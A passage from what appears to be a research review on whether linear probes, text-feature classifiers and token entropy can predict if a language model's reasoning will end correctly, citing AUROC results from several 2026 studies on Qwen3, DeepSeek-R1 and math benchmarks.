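The fading that Bulut observed contrasts with *ChainSearch* (2026), where linear probes on a synthetic reasoning task generally predicted correctness better as the reasoning went on. The difference may depend on where and how a probe reads the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes on single positions did little better than guessing at predicting the final multiple-choice answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, while probes that could combine information from many positions succeeded. This supports the view that a signal can be present during the reasoning but hard to extract, though it doesn't show that the same is true at the end of the prompt.

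Even a probe on the whole solution has limits. Subhnil and colleagues trained one that had an AUROC of 0.81 for both Qwen3 models. A classifier using eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model checked its work or changed course, had 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. For the larger model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the wrong solutions that had passed a point of no return, compared with 47% of the errors that the model could still have corrected. A solution that has settled on a wrong path can therefore be hard to distinguish from a correct one.

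Entropy over the whole response does contain information about the attempt. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, *REWIND* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.746 for average token entropy. Among problems where the model gave both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones had higher average entropy in 88% of cases. Problem difficulty can't explain that result, because the comparison is between responses to the same problem.

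*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports that a classifier using uncertainty predicts correctness better as it sees more of the response, with AUROCs of up to 0.801 by the 300th token on GSM8K. According to *ERR+* (2026), entropy falls clearly after an exploratory start in correct solutions but stays high in wrong ones. Because correct solutions often start with high entropy too, high entropy near the beginning is a poor warning of an error.
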